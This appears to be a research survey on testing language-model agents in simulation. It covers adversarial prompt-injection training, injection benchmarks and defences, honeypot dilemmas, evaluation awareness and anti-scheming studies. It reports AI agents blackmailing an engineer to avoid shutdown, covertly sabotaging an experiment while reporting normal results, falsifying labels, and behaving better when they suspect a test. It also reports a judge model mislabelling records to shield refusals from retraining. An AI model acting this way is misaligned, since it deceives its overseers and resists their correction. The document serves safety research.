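Language-model agents are easier to test outside their simulators than cars or robots are, because a real browser costs little to run and a failed attempt damages nothing. Researchers can train an agent on imagined web pages and then give it the same tasks on working ones. AdvSim2Real, the web-agent project from the first section, did this for part of its training.

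### Training on imagined web pages

Hashmi and colleagues train a small language model with 4 billion parameters as the agent. The world model, which simulates its environment, has 14 billion, and the judge, which grades each run, has 27 billion. Both stay frozen during training, so every version of the agent faces the same simulator and grading standard.

The test has 150 form-filling tasks built from ten templates. The agent may have to apply a returns policy, work out a total, or find the cheapest item that meets several conditions. Each page also has two fields that the agent must leave unchanged and two buttons that it must not press.

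Training begins with the curriculum stage, which favours half-solved tasks, with only partial success. In the agent's first update in one recorded run, all six attempts had the same outcome in 178 of 300 groups, so the agent learned nothing from 59% of the groups.

In the adversarial stage, the adversary earns a reward only for turning a success into a failure:

1. The agent attempts a task several times without an attack, and the program saves each run.
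2. The adversary proposes an instruction and the step at which it should appear.
3. The program replays each saved run up to that step. The world model adds the notice to the next page, and the agent continues from there.
4. The judge grades the new ending.

Leaving aside a small penalty for repetitive attacks, the reward is:

successful runs that the attack turned into failures / all successful runs

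If four of six runs succeeded and the attack makes three of those four fail, the adversary's reward is 0.75. The two runs that had already failed don't count, so the adversary gains nothing from tasks that are too hard for the agent.

This reward has a similar purpose to regret, but the adversary can earn it in full for a task that no agent could complete, much like a traffic adversary that causes unavoidable crashes. This can happen because the world model sometimes removes a control that the task requires when it adds the notice, and no check excludes such pages.

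### How much each stage contributed

The table shows the share of the 150 tasks that the judge marked as complete. The learned adversaries are the three versions saved during training, and Kimi-K3 is the more capable outside model.

| Agent | No attack | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| Curriculum stage only | 79.3% | 54.3% | Not tested |
| Adversarial stage only | 76.7% | 57.0% | Not tested |
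| Both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

Task completion under the learned adversaries rose by 9.4 points overall, and 6.3 of those points had been gained by the end of the curriculum stage, which contained no attacks. A more competent agent completes more tasks whether or not someone interferes. However, an agent that skipped the curriculum ended up almost as robust, so the curriculum's clearest lasting benefit was to the agent's ordinary skill at the tasks.

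Looking only at tasks that the agent completed without an attack helps separate resistance from skill. The learned adversaries made the untrained agent fail 40% to 46% of these tasks and the fully trained agent fail 31% to 39%, so resistance improved modestly. Against Kimi-K3, a single notice per run still lowered the completion rate by 50.6 points for the trained agent and 51.9 points for the untrained one.

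Hashmi and colleagues did not test the curriculum-only agent against Kimi-K3, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7-point gain came from practice against attacks. They repeated the evaluations but not the training, so another training run might have produced a different gain. An untrained model with 9 billion parameters completed 57.0% of tasks under the learned adversaries, about the same as the trained agent, which has less than half as many parameters.

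### The same tasks in a real browser

The skill the agent learned on simulated pages carried over to working pages in a browser. The researchers served the same starting pages in Chromium and replaced the judge with a program that checked the submitted form. The success rate rose from 25.6% for the untrained agent to 44.4% after the curriculum stage, and the share of correct field values rose from 52.5% to 73.2%.

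Absolute success rates in the world model did not transfer to the browser. After the curriculum stage, the agent completed 79.3% of tasks in the world model, nearly twice its rate in the browser. Among pairs of runs matched by task and random seed, 36.4% succeeded only in the world model and 1.6% only in the browser.

The browser rejected some badly formed actions that the world model had accepted, but few runs failed for that reason alone. Wrong values were a much larger problem, appearing in 51% of the trained agent's browser runs. The world model could display values the agent had never entered, and the judge could miss arithmetic errors. During training, the judge accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042. On tasks that required the cheapest item meeting every condition, no version of the agent passed the browser check in any of its 60 runs, although the judge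 had accepted 40% to 58% of the corresponding runs in the world model.

The clearest improvement was a drop in the share of browser runs in which the agent never submitted the form, from 16.2% to 2.0%.

The researchers never ran the adversarially trained agent in the browser, even without attacks. All the evidence for its robustness comes from one judge's verdicts inside one world model. GPT-Red's attacks worked on a live vending-machine agent after practice in simulation, but AdvSim2Real has no equivalent test of its defence. The researchers could run one by inserting the notices into the existing browser pages and using the same form check.

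### Pages with instructions worth following

Many injection tests are too easy for the defender because every instruction on a page comes from an attacker. On a real shopping site, a message asking the customer to log in before paying is part of the task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated environment in which every task includes at least one such helpful instruction and requires the agent to change its plan. In AgentDojo, the older benchmark used to test SecPO and PIPETTE, only 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan.

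AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. They take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 test cases. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertising banner.

The table shows some of the results. PIGuard is a filter that looks for malicious text, and DRIFT makes a plan in advance but can revise it. The Meta SecAlign model is based on Llama 3.3 70B.

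| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o, PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Meta SecAlign offered the best balance of these, but it did much worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time and it completed about 80% of tasks under attack. Its attack success rate on AgentDyn was also not far below that of the original Llama. However, the original Llama completed only one task in ten, so it may also have been too incompetent to carry out an attacker's instructions, which would make the training look less effective than it was.

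On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it commits to a plan before reading any outside content. All of AgentDyn's tasks are unsuited to this approach, so the result exaggerates how often CaMeL would fail to complete tasks in everyday use. It still shows that a defence that looks practical on one benchmark can be useless on another.

The security results are less informative because all the attacks used one well-known template. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and an adaptive attacker later broke Meta-SecAlign in most of Chen and colleagues' test cases. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports better results on AgentDyn for a separate monitor, with no successful attacks and 48.3% of tasks completed when there was no attack, but its attacks used the same template. SecPO's training did not reduce task completion on AgentDyn,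 so a trained defence need not make an agent reject helpful instructions.

### Dilemmas that tempt the agent itself

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, for example when breaking a rule would help it reach its goal. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, an agent that manages a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

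In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this kind of misconduct from Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misconduct in three honeypots involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table compares training datasets, with their sizes in tokens.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
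| Close copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, with reasons for the behaviour | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More close copies with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of close copies contained about 10,000 examples in which the model declined an opportunity for misconduct very similar to those in the tests. Training on them removed only about a third of the misconduct.

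The researchers wanted responses that gave reasons, so they generated the examples with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to discuss its values without being asked. The reasons appeared in the visible response, not in a hidden reasoning trace.

In the advice data, the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. For example, the user could reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight, and the model explains what to consider. These conversations involve no autonomous action, yet training on 3 million tokens of them matched the best result from close copies, which took 28 times as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

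The quality of the answers mattered at least as much to this result as the kind of question. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, and in the last one it revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

Explanations may also help against planted instructions. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted attacks into recordings of successful tasks and sampled what an agent would do next. A stronger model then explained why the correct action was better than the agent's attempts, and they trained the agent on the explanation and the correct action. A learned attacker succeeded less than 20% of the time against this agent, compared with more than 60% against Meta SecAlign. The attacker's goals and wording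 were new, but the test covered single steps, not complete tasks.

### Why training on the test can hide a problem

A honeypot is useful because it samples a set of situations too large to test in full. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 22% of all difficult situations, and the tests resemble 5% of them. Training on close copies of the tests lowers the rate to 1% in that 5% but only to 20% elsewhere. The overall rate is then still about 19%, but the developer would measure only 1% on the tests and could no longer use them to detect the problem.

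Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader training. Direct training can be sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, but Kutasov and colleagues regard misbehaviour in the honeypots as a sign of a general weakness.

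They trace this weakness to earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have reverted to patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn against people. Consistent with this explanation, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test.

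This gap may also explain why adding unused tools helped. The researchers took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of tools that were useless for answering it, along with more varied background instructions. Scores on the honeypots improved faster during reinforcement learning as a result. If tools appear only in training for ordinary tasks, a model can associate its safety training with chats alone. Adding tools to safety training breaks this association, much as domain randomisation varies a floor's colour so that a robot does not depend on it. The effect was small, and because the researchers changed the tools and the background instructions together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

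All these results come from Anthropic's own models in simulated situations. The researchers also warn that their methods would not prevent a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

### A simulation gap the agent can notice

A driving policy may exploit a flaw in its simulator without having any concept of a simulator, whereas a language model is trained on text that discusses AI tests and can recognise when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It means that the agent can detect the gap between simulation and real use and act on it.

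Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent believes it is being tested. The measured rate of misconduct is then:

a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured rate is 18.1%. If a later version suspects a test in 60% of runs, the measured rate drops to 8.6%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but the agent behaves no better in real use, where it seldom suspects a test.

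Models carry information that could help distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in every model. However, a classifier may pick up differences in style, so this result does not show that a model believes it is being tested or would act on that belief.

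### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training study in which evaluation awareness complicated an apparent success. Scheming means pretending to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

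Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which others built independently of the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

A second test used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. Deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% in this test, a little over twofold, compared with about thirtyfold in the first. The two reductions are not directly comparable because the tests used different measures.

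Evaluation awareness may explain part of the difference. After training, the models more often mentioned that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and less common when they inserted them. Some of the improvement in the artificial tests may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

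In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI traced this reasoning to an earlier stage of o3's training. During reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, before any safety training, the share of runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also measured "metagaming", a broader category of any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model from outside the scenario.

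Later safety training had mixed effects on metagaming:

- In an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs.
- In a scenario about falsifying a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned better behaviour, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down.
- In a scenario where a high score would block the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

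In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The models and search method differed from those used in alignment tests, but the figures suggest that metagaming is far rarer in ordinary use.

### Why more scenarios may not be enough

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model follows its developer's intentions or its own prediction of what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders value honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

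A late version of o3, taken before safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

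Developers usually correct a policy that has learned the wrong rule by adding scenarios where that rule fails. For example, a driving policy that brakes only for red cars will hit a blue one, and the penalty corrects it. But a model that accurately predicts the grader earns full reward in every scenario the grader scores correctly, and so does a model that follows the developer's intentions. Adding more of these scenarios therefore doesn't favour the second model over the first. The two behave differently only when there is no grader or the grader is wrong.

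This argument applies most strongly to models that are good at predicting graders. The experiment used versions of o3 without safety training, so its figures do not describe the model that people used.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has only a small effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were observed.

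A model's statements about being tested are also an incomplete measure of whether it recognises a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its 0% rate may have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing activations can have side effects, so 7% is not necessarily its rate in a real situation.

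The effect of test awareness seems to differ between models and scenarios, so a low misconduct rate is hard to interpret when awareness is high. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists several recent cases. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In October, Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved less than earlier models and mentioned tests more often. In February, Apollo had declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6.

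### What simulated dilemmas can show

Lynch and colleagues used their summer 2026 simulations to look for new kinds of failure. An automated auditor, itself a language model, played the other people in each scenario and simulated the agent's tools. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment it had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them, for instance by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting a normal result. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs.

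Such a test can show that a failure is possible, that it recurs and how it unfolds, which gives developers something specific to look for. Because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce the failure, its rate in the test does not show how often it happens in real use. They also adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a model may have a low rate only because the scenarios were not adjusted against it. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14% in the same scenario.

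Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so it did not behave better in the runs where it mentioned a test.

The simulations also exposed a weakness in the language-model judges that often supply rewards in simulated training. The researchers asked language models whether an agent had followed its operator's instructions in records where it had refused for ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4% of the time when told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the error rate was 3.3%. With a stricter definition of compliance, the model labelled 92.2% of the records correctly even under the original consequence. Developers can avoid relying on a judge when ordinary code can check a task's outcome,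 such as a submitted web form.
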